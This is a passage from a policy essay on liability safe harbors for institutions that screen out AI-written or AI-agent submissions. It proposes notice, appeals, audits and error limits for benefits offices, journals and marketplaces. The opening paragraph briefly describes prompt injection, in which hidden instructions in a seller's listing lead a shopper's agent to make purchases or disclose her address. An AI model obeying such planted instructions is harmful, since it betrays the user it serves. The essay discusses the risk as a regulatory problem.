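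Prompt injection is a more relevant danger. A dishonest seller can hide instructions in a product listing, and a shopper's agent may mistake them for hers and make a purchase or disclose her address. This can happen even when the agent is registered and authorized. The bill's separate interface would help the platform identify the affected agents and cut them off.

That only works for agents that use the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser. Since Amazon v. Perplexity, the developer of such an agent faces less risk under anti-hacking law, at least in the western states. It might not register, and so avoid the duties of loyalty that come with registration.

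### Who pays when an agent errs?

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks her agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. Suppose she expected to pay $300 and the room costs $900. The hotel received a valid booking, the platform only passed it on, and the provider can blame the vague instruction. The bill doesn't settle who bears the extra $600.

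Zhang and Xu would make the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The provider would be responsible if the agent booked the wrong city, but not if it plausibly interpreted a vague word like "good." Goodman adds that it may be hard to tell whether an agent guessed wrong about a user's wishes or favored its own provider.

The June draft would have federal agencies form a working group to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. The group's mandate mentions harm to businesses and the government but not to users. Users could be harmed too. If an agent entered the wrong income on a benefits application, the office might overpay and demand the money back months later, after the recipient had spent it on rent.

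### The institutions the bill leaves out

The bill would not cover benefits offices, courts or journals, because they are not consumer-facing businesses of the kind it describes and hardly any of them has 50 million customers. Most employers would fall outside it too. The bill could therefore give people a federal right to have an agent shop for them, but not to have one apply for housing benefit.

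One reason for the narrow scope is that the FTC mainly polices commerce. Another, which Goodman points out, is that staying within commerce avoids the most serious free speech objections. But the bill's size threshold would be the wrong test for public bodies, since a small housing office may be the only office that can decide an applicant's claim.

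## Which conditions should a safe harbor for screening carry?

The laws described so far all let a company block, remove or refuse something, but they differ in what the company then owes the person affected.

| Law | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Time limit | Penalty for abuse | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, section 512 | After a complaint only | No | Counter-notice, then court | Restoration in 10 to 14 business days | Damages for knowing lies | None |
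| Section 230(c)(2) | No | No | No | None | None | None |
| FCC call blocking | Code 603+ | Only that the network blocked the call | Free contact point | Status update in 24 hours | Free handling only for good-faith complaints | None |
| Credit disputes, section 611 | Yes | Yes | New dispute with the missing information | Notice in 5 business days | Bureau may drop frivolous disputes | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, except for deceptive bulk advertising | Yes | Free complaint, then an outside body | 6 months to complain | Suspension after a warning | Yearly reports |
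| Take It Down Act | No | No | No | 48 hours to remove | None | None |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | To the agent's provider | Yes | To the FTC | 14 days to fix a fault | Blocking after repeated fraud | Reports on refusals |

Section 230(c)(2) and the Take It Down Act offer the least because Congress was worried about harmful material that gets through. The Digital Services Act offers the most and is the only one that requires companies to report how often their automated tools may err. Lawmakers could borrow most of the conditions for a screening safe harbor from these seven laws, but none sets a maximum error rate, so they would have to look elsewhere for that limit and for a way to measure errors.

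The conditions below start from the benefits office, where a wrongful exclusion does the most harm.

### What the protection should cover

The safe harbor should bar only claims for damages over a wrongful exclusion. A court could still order the office to consider an application, as it can order a host that qualifies under section 512 to block a particular file.

The safe harbor should not cover claims of discrimination or anticompetitive motives. If it covered discrimination claims, an employer could reject every applicant whose English looks machine-made and defend against a lawsuit by showing that it had sent each of them a letter. The FCC's rule is a precedent for both limits. To keep their protection, carriers must apply their analytics "in a non-discriminatory, competitively neutral manner," according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

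Employers could fairly object that they mostly fear discrimination claims, so this safe harbor would give them little reason to accept its conditions. That is a good reason to leave hiring out of it. An employer that audited its filter anyway could still use the results in court to show that the filter caused no disparity.

The institution should have to prove that it met the conditions. Another part of the same federal regulation works this way. A company that calls a number without consent because the number has a new owner can escape liability if it checked a national database first and the database was wrong, but it must prove both.

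How much protection an institution loses should depend on whom its lapse affects. If it forgets to send one applicant a notice, it should lose protection only against that applicant's claim. If it skips an audit or exceeds its error limit, it should lose protection against claims from everyone it excluded in that period, because those lapses affect them all.

Many public bodies already face little liability for damages, so they could ignore these conditions, much as internet providers can after the Cox decision. Public bodies should therefore have to give notice, offer review and restore filing dates whether or not they want the protection, just as phone carriers must provide a contact point. The safe harbor could then be a reward for offices that also accept audits and an error limit.

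### Notice and a route around the detector

A woman who doesn't know that a filter discarded her application can't object, so the office should write to her on the day it happens. The statement of reasons that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires is a good template. The office's letter could be short:

*We have not considered your application of March 3, because our software found that it matches 40 others sent from one account. If you applied for yourself, call this number or reply to this letter by September 3. You do not need to show that you wrote the application without AI.*

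The safe harbor should not copy two features of Article 17. According to the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, the article applies only when the host has the user's electronic contact details, but a benefits applicant may have given only a postal address or the wrong email address. The office should give every applicant a receipt number that she can use to check her status online or by phone. Article 17 also exempts deceptive bulk advertising, and the host decides what qualifies. If the office had a similar exemption for bulk junk, an honest applicant would hear nothing when the filter mistook her for a spammer. A caseworker should have to review a batch before the office skips the notices.

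The letters cost almost nothing, and abusers learn little from them if they name only the rule.

The office also needs to offer a way to apply that involves no AI detector. Someone whose natural writing style looks machine-made will probably trigger the detector again when she appeals, so she needs a phone line, an in-person counter or a verified login where nobody asks who wrote the text. As a precedent, Medicaid requires states to accept applications by several routes. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act also requires online services to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

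If 500 of the 10,000 applicants in the base-rate example phoned, and each call took twenty minutes of a caseworker's time at $45 an hour, the calls would cost $7,500. That is nearly half of the $15,600 the office saves by leaving 1,040 applications unread, although most benefits offices already run a phone line. The alternative route could also mean longer waits for people the filter flags. To prevent that, the office should put phone applications in the same queue as other applications and publish the average wait for each route.

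### Human review and the original filing date

When an applicant objects, a person should read the application within ten days, or the application should return to the queue automatically. Ten days is a judgment, set between the 30 days credit bureaus have to investigate a dispute and the two days in which phone companies aim to settle most complaints. It is longer than the phone companies' target because a caseworker has more to read.

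In the base-rate example, reviewing the roughly 78 appeals would cost about $1,170, but agents that appealed every exclusion would eliminate the saving. Limiting each application to one free appeal and merging duplicates would avoid part of that cost. If most appeals still come from entitled people, the problem is that the filter wrongly excludes them.

Most wrongly excluded people never appeal, so a successful appeal should help others too. The FCC's rules offer a useful precedent. Carriers that block whole patterns of calls without letting customers opt out must first decide that the pattern is highly likely to be illegal, and must stop as soon as they know the blocked calls are likely lawful. Likewise, if a caseworker finds that the rule about matching applications excluded a family of genuine applicants who shared one account, the office should recheck everyone else that rule excluded.

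An applicant who wins her appeal should keep her original filing date. Without this condition, the woman in the first example would start receiving housing benefit but still lose three months of payments. Keeping the date would only require the office to pay what it would have owed anyway.

Companies could file thousands of nearly blank forms to reserve early dates, so the office could require a minimum of information. The American food assistance program, for example, counts an application from the day it arrives if it has a name, an address and a signature. Where places are limited, as with research grants, giving one applicant an early date can also push out another. The institution should then consider the restored application next, without taking back a place it has already awarded.

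### A limit on wrongful exclusions

A filter can comply with every rule on notice and motive and still turn away many entitled people. A cap on the false exclusion rate would limit this directly.

Suppose that a wrongly excluded applicant loses $2,000 in benefits, which the office keeps although the legislature meant the money for her. In the base-rate example, the filter wrongly excludes 1% of valid applications, so 90 people lose a total of $180,000 to save the office $15,600. At a rate of 0.1%, nine people would lose a total of $18,000 and the office would save about $14,400. If three of them appealed and won, the remaining loss would be $12,000, less than the office saves. On these invented figures, a benefits office needs a limit of about 0.1%, and 1% is far too lax.

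The limit would also stop an office from refusing applications merely because AI wrote them, since such a policy would break the limit if even one in 500 entitled applicants used a chatbot. The office would have to filter by conduct instead, for example by holding back duplicates and applications from unverified bulk senders.

A limit on the false exclusion rate depends on audits, because an office that refuses applications without reading them can only estimate the rate from a sample. Choosing the limit is also a political decision, and the people affected by the mistakes should have a say in it. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, similarly recommends examining safe harbors for AI with input from affected people as well as from those who would receive the protection.

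### Why audits must sample the exclusions

An audit can find wrongful exclusions only if someone reads what the filter excluded. If 90 of the office's 1,040 exclusions are wrong and caseworkers read a random sample of 200, they should find about 17 errors. Allowing for chance, the office could then estimate that roughly 5% to 13% of all exclusions are wrong, affecting about 50 to 135 people.

| Method | Errors found | What the office would conclude |
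|---|---|---|
| Count successful appeals | About 31 | 3% of exclusions are wrong |
| Read 200 of all 10,000 applications | About 2 | Very little |
| Read 200 of the 1,040 exclusions | About 17 | 5% to 13% of exclusions are wrong |
| Read all 1,040 exclusions | 90 | 8.7% of exclusions are wrong |

Under the earlier assumptions, appeals alone would reveal about a third of the errors. The audit takes 67 hours and costs $3,000, about a fifth of what the filter saves.

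The office admitted about 8,910 valid applications, so the audit result corresponds to a false exclusion rate between 0.6% and 1.5%. This shows that the office exceeded a limit of 0.1%, but not whether it met a limit of 1%. An auditor should therefore withdraw protection only when the whole range lies above the limit, and draw a larger sample when the range includes the limit. Under that rule and a 1% limit, an office with a true rate of 2% would still lose protection about 19 times in 20.

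A sample of 200 exclusions can also expose unequal treatment. In the earlier example, where second-language writers sent a tenth of the applications, about 27 of the sampled exclusions would be theirs, and 9 of those (33%) would be wrong. About 9 of the other 173 (5%) would also be wrong. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the auditor would have to know who writes in a second language, which applicants may not want to disclose.

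This method fails when the volume of junk is very large. If 100,000 junk applications arrived with the 9,000 valid ones, the same filter would exclude 95,000 junk applications and 90 valid ones. A sample of 200 excluded applications would probably contain no errors, but that result would be compatible with an error share of up to 1.5%, or more than 1,400 people wrongly excluded. The auditor should sample senders instead of applications, so that a company that submits 50,000 forms counts once.

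American unemployment insurance already has an audit of this kind. Under the Denied Claims Accuracy program, states check samples of the claims they refused, and the federal Labor Department uses the results to assess the states, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the workers' rights group NELP. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing that year's samples of paid and denied claims.

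A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, with made-up results for a placeholder state called ZZ, illustrates how precise such checks can be. It lists 24,304 refusals on financial grounds, such as having earned too little to qualify. Auditors read 128 of them and found 11.55% improper, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The rate is 0.76% for refusals based on how a job ended. Auditors should sample each type of refusal separately, because an overall average would hide a fifteenfold difference like this one.

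According to *Supporting Statement Part B*, which describes the program's sampling method, states draw their samples from "formal, documented denial decisions". An application that a filter deleted before anyone ruled on it would never enter the sample. To avoid this gap, a screening audit must draw its sample from the filter's own log.

Someone also has to oversee the auditors. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that private certifiers chartered by the state's attorney general audit AI developers. In return, the developers would gain a defense against some injury lawsuits. Haykel (2025) objects in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the certifiers might compete for clients by being lax, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. An audit could also be out of date within weeks. The NTIA quotes a similar warning from the Future Society, a nonprofit, that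 companies may commission audits for "liability-washing", or buying a certificate to avoid being sued.

Audits of screening are less vulnerable to these problems because caseworkers already know how to tell a valid application from an invalid one. A regulator could choose the sample so the office couldn't leave out awkward cases. The readers could receive the 200 exclusions mixed with applications the filter admitted, without being told which were which. This would add little work, because staff have to read the admitted applications anyway. The office should repeat the audit every three months and after any major change to the filter.

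### Records, small institutions and an end date

The office must keep each excluded submission, the rule that excluded it and the outcome of any appeal, because it can't audit or restore an application it has deleted. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. The FCC requires carriers to give customers, on request, a list of the calls they blocked in the previous 28 days. Storage is cheap, but the files would contain income and health details of people the office had turned away, and hackers might steal them. The office should delete the files once the appeal deadline and the next audit have passed, unless a dispute is pending.

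Small institutions need lighter duties, because a journal with one part-time editor can't run a compliance department. The Digital Services Act sensibly exempts small companies from running a complaint system and publishing reports, but still requires small hosts to give users reasons for restrictions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, how fast copyright law requires a host to remove material also depends on the host's type and size.

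Small institutions are the most likely to use an unreliable free detector, so they shouldn't be exempt from accuracy requirements. A safe harbor could let any institution with fewer than 200 exclusions in an audit period have a person read all of them instead of drawing a sample. A journal that excluded 60 papers would need about 20 hours if an editor spent 20 minutes on each. Lawmakers should base this threshold on exclusions rather than staff size, because a small office with an aggressive filter can turn away thousands of people.

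Finally, the protection should expire. When the flood in the base-rate example falls to 100 junk applications, the filter excludes 194 applications, about half of them valid. The rule for small numbers would then require staff to read all 194, so the filter would save no work and the office would have no reason to keep it. An end date would also give an office that isn't watching its numbers a reason to drop the filter. Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, emergency measures that the European Commission requires of large platforms in a crisis can last at most three months. A benefits office could similarly renew its filter every three months if a fresh audit showed the flood was continuing.

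The law should also lapse after perhaps five years unless the legislature renews it, since detectors and agents will both have changed. Institutions may object that they won't invest in a careful filter if the law might lapse. Continuing to protect exclusions made before then would answer part of that concern.

### Which conditions rest on evidence?

Evidence is strongest for notice, the route around the detector and audits of excluded submissions. Few people contest removals, even when they would probably win, and detectors misjudge some groups of writers much more often than others. The case for audits rests partly on arithmetic, and public agencies have shown in unemployment insurance that they can carry them out. Support for human review is weaker because the outside adjudicator in the Tilburg experiment corrected mistakes but did little to make hosts more careful, and that adjudicator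 never erred.

The filing date follows from what the institution owes the applicant, and no experiment could settle it. The numbers, including the ten days, the 0.1%, the 200 exclusions and the five years, are judgments that a legislature could reasonably change. Nobody has tested the conditions together.

### A benefits agency, a journal and a marketplace

The same conditions need different settings in different institutions. The figures in the table are proposals.

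| | Benefits agency | Scholarly journal | Online marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable grounds for exclusion | Duplicates, abuse, false identity | A published rule on authorship | Security, fraud, excessive requests |
| Who gets the notice | Applicant | Author | Shopper and agent's provider |
| Review | 10 days, then back in the queue | 4 weeks | 2 business days |
| What a successful appeal restores | Place in the queue and filing date | Place in the queue and "received" date | The agent's access |
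| Limit on wrongful exclusions | 0.1% of valid applications | 1% of eligible papers | 1% of affected shoppers |
| Claims the safe harbor bars | Damages | Breach of contract | Penalties for each user |

At a benefits agency, the conditions mainly protect people who cannot apply elsewhere. Suppose a tenant's agent shares an account with 40 other applicants, and the filter holds back her application. She receives a letter that day and phones a week later. A caseworker confirms that she is a tenant with a valid claim and returns her application to the queue with its original date. The caseworker also checks and releases the other 40 applications. The tenant loses about two weeks instead of three months, and she loses no money.

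A journal can decline papers that AI wrote, as long as it has published that rule. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for a general presumption in favor of agents, accept that some online spaces have core interests that conflict with an influx of agents, even if the agents cost the site nothing. If a detector flags a paper, an editor should review it and decide whether to decline it. Authors should be able to reply with whatever evidence they have, such as notes, drafts or data, because not everyone keeps a version history.

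The "received" date matters to researchers because it can help settle who made a discovery first. But a journal hardly ever faces a lawsuit for refusing a paper, so legal protection is a weak incentive to meet the conditions. Funders and universities could provide a better one by paying publication fees only to journals that meet them. A company that runs submission software for many journals could audit all of them, so that part-time editors wouldn't have to do it.

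When an online marketplace blocks an agent, the person excluded is typically a shopper who can still shop by hand, so the harm to her is small. But the marketplace may be blocking the agent to protect its own shopping assistant, so the most important conditions are that it applies the same request limits to that assistant and publishes its refusals. It should count affected shoppers instead of blocked requests, because one faulty agent can send thousands of requests a minute. The refusal notice needs two versions, a code the agent can act on and a plain sentence for the shopper.

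Today a marketplace faces little liability for blocking agents, so a safe harbor alone would have little effect. The AI AGENT Act would impose penalties for each affected user, so a safe harbor would be most useful under that law. With the safe harbor, a marketplace would owe no penalty for a good-faith error if it followed its published standards, told the shopper about the block and reviewed complaints within two business days.

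### Rivals to a safe harbor

Full immunity is the simplest alternative. It costs nothing to administer and lets an institution win a lawsuit at the start. It suits an email provider or a hobby magazine, which owes senders nothing, but not an institution that owes people a decision, because it removes the main reason to be careful. The FCC gave a similar reason in 2025, when it refused blanket protection for carriers that left a number off their blocking lists. It said such protection would leave the requirement "toothless".

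A legislature could instead leave screening to ordinary negligence law, which holds an institution liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts could adapt to new technology case by case, and uncertainty about liability would keep institutions cautious. But a court needs some standard of reasonable care, and Haykel points out that few are accepted for AI, though he is writing about lawsuits against developers.

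Rules on shared fault could also defeat deserving claims. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even 1% at fault for her own harm usually recovers nothing, so an applicant whose agent mistyped her postcode might lose her whole case. Haykel suggests that courts should presume a developer liable if it departed from published best practice, unless it shows otherwise. A similar presumption for screening would give institutions a reason to follow the conditions in this section without promising them protection. But it wouldn't help someone who never learned that a filter had excluded her.

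A law could instead require every institution of a certain kind to send notices, review objections and restore filing dates, with a regulator enforcing the duty. This would also protect people screened out by institutions that never join a voluntary safe harbor, which may include those with the worst filters. Haykel makes the same criticism of voluntary schemes for AI developers. Such a duty is hard to enforce, though. European platforms have a duty to engage with outside dispute bodies, yet in most cases Appeals Centre Europe still had to rule without seeing the material. Fining a public office also mostly moves money from one public budget to another. Automatic consequences, such as returning an unreviewed application to the queue, work better.

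The law should place a direct duty on public bodies and use a safe harbor only to supplement it. The safe harbor matters more for platforms that face large penalties.

The last alternative is to spend money so that the institution refuses less traffic. *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, by RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new democratic tools, describes a dispute over a go-kart track in Sydney. With help from AI, the track's supporters sent the city council 3,682 submissions totaling 345,000 words. The previous record was 800 submissions. The track's operator said that staff would need 45 days to read them. At 200 words a minute, reading them would take about 29 hours, so most of the 45 days would have to be spent on other work, such as logging and summarizing, which software can speed up.

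RadicalxChange recommends software that groups similar opinions and looks for positions that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand identical letters then count as one view, so flooding a council with copies gains nothing and the council needn't block anyone. This could work well for public consultations, which are meant to find out what people think. It can't replace individual decisions at a benefits office, because 10,000 people who make the same claim are each entitled to an answer.

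The office could still hire someone to read all 1,040 applications, and in the base-rate example that would clearly be better. The filter saves $15,600, but the audit and appeals cost about $4,170, leaving $11,430. Of the 90 people wrongly excluded, 31 win their appeals and the audit finds about 11 of the others, so about 48 remain shut out. The office saves about $240 for each of them, while each loses $2,000.

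The result changes in a large flood of junk applications. With 100,000 of them, reading everything would cost about $1.6 million. After paying for the appeals, the filter would save over $20,000 for each person it still wrongly shut out. The office could spend part of that money looking for those people, for instance by phoning everyone who sent a single application and never replied to the notice.

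Capacity also takes time to build. Schmitz and colleagues say lasting solutions include structured forms, automatic processing of routine cases and paying some benefits without an application. They warn that large redesigns need cooperation between agencies and often new laws, and can take years or even decades. In the 13 cases where governments redesigned a service in response, the changes were all small, such as a way to check whether a case number is genuine. A filter that the office must renew every three months can cover the time it takes to hire and train caseworkers, but a redesign will usually take much longer.
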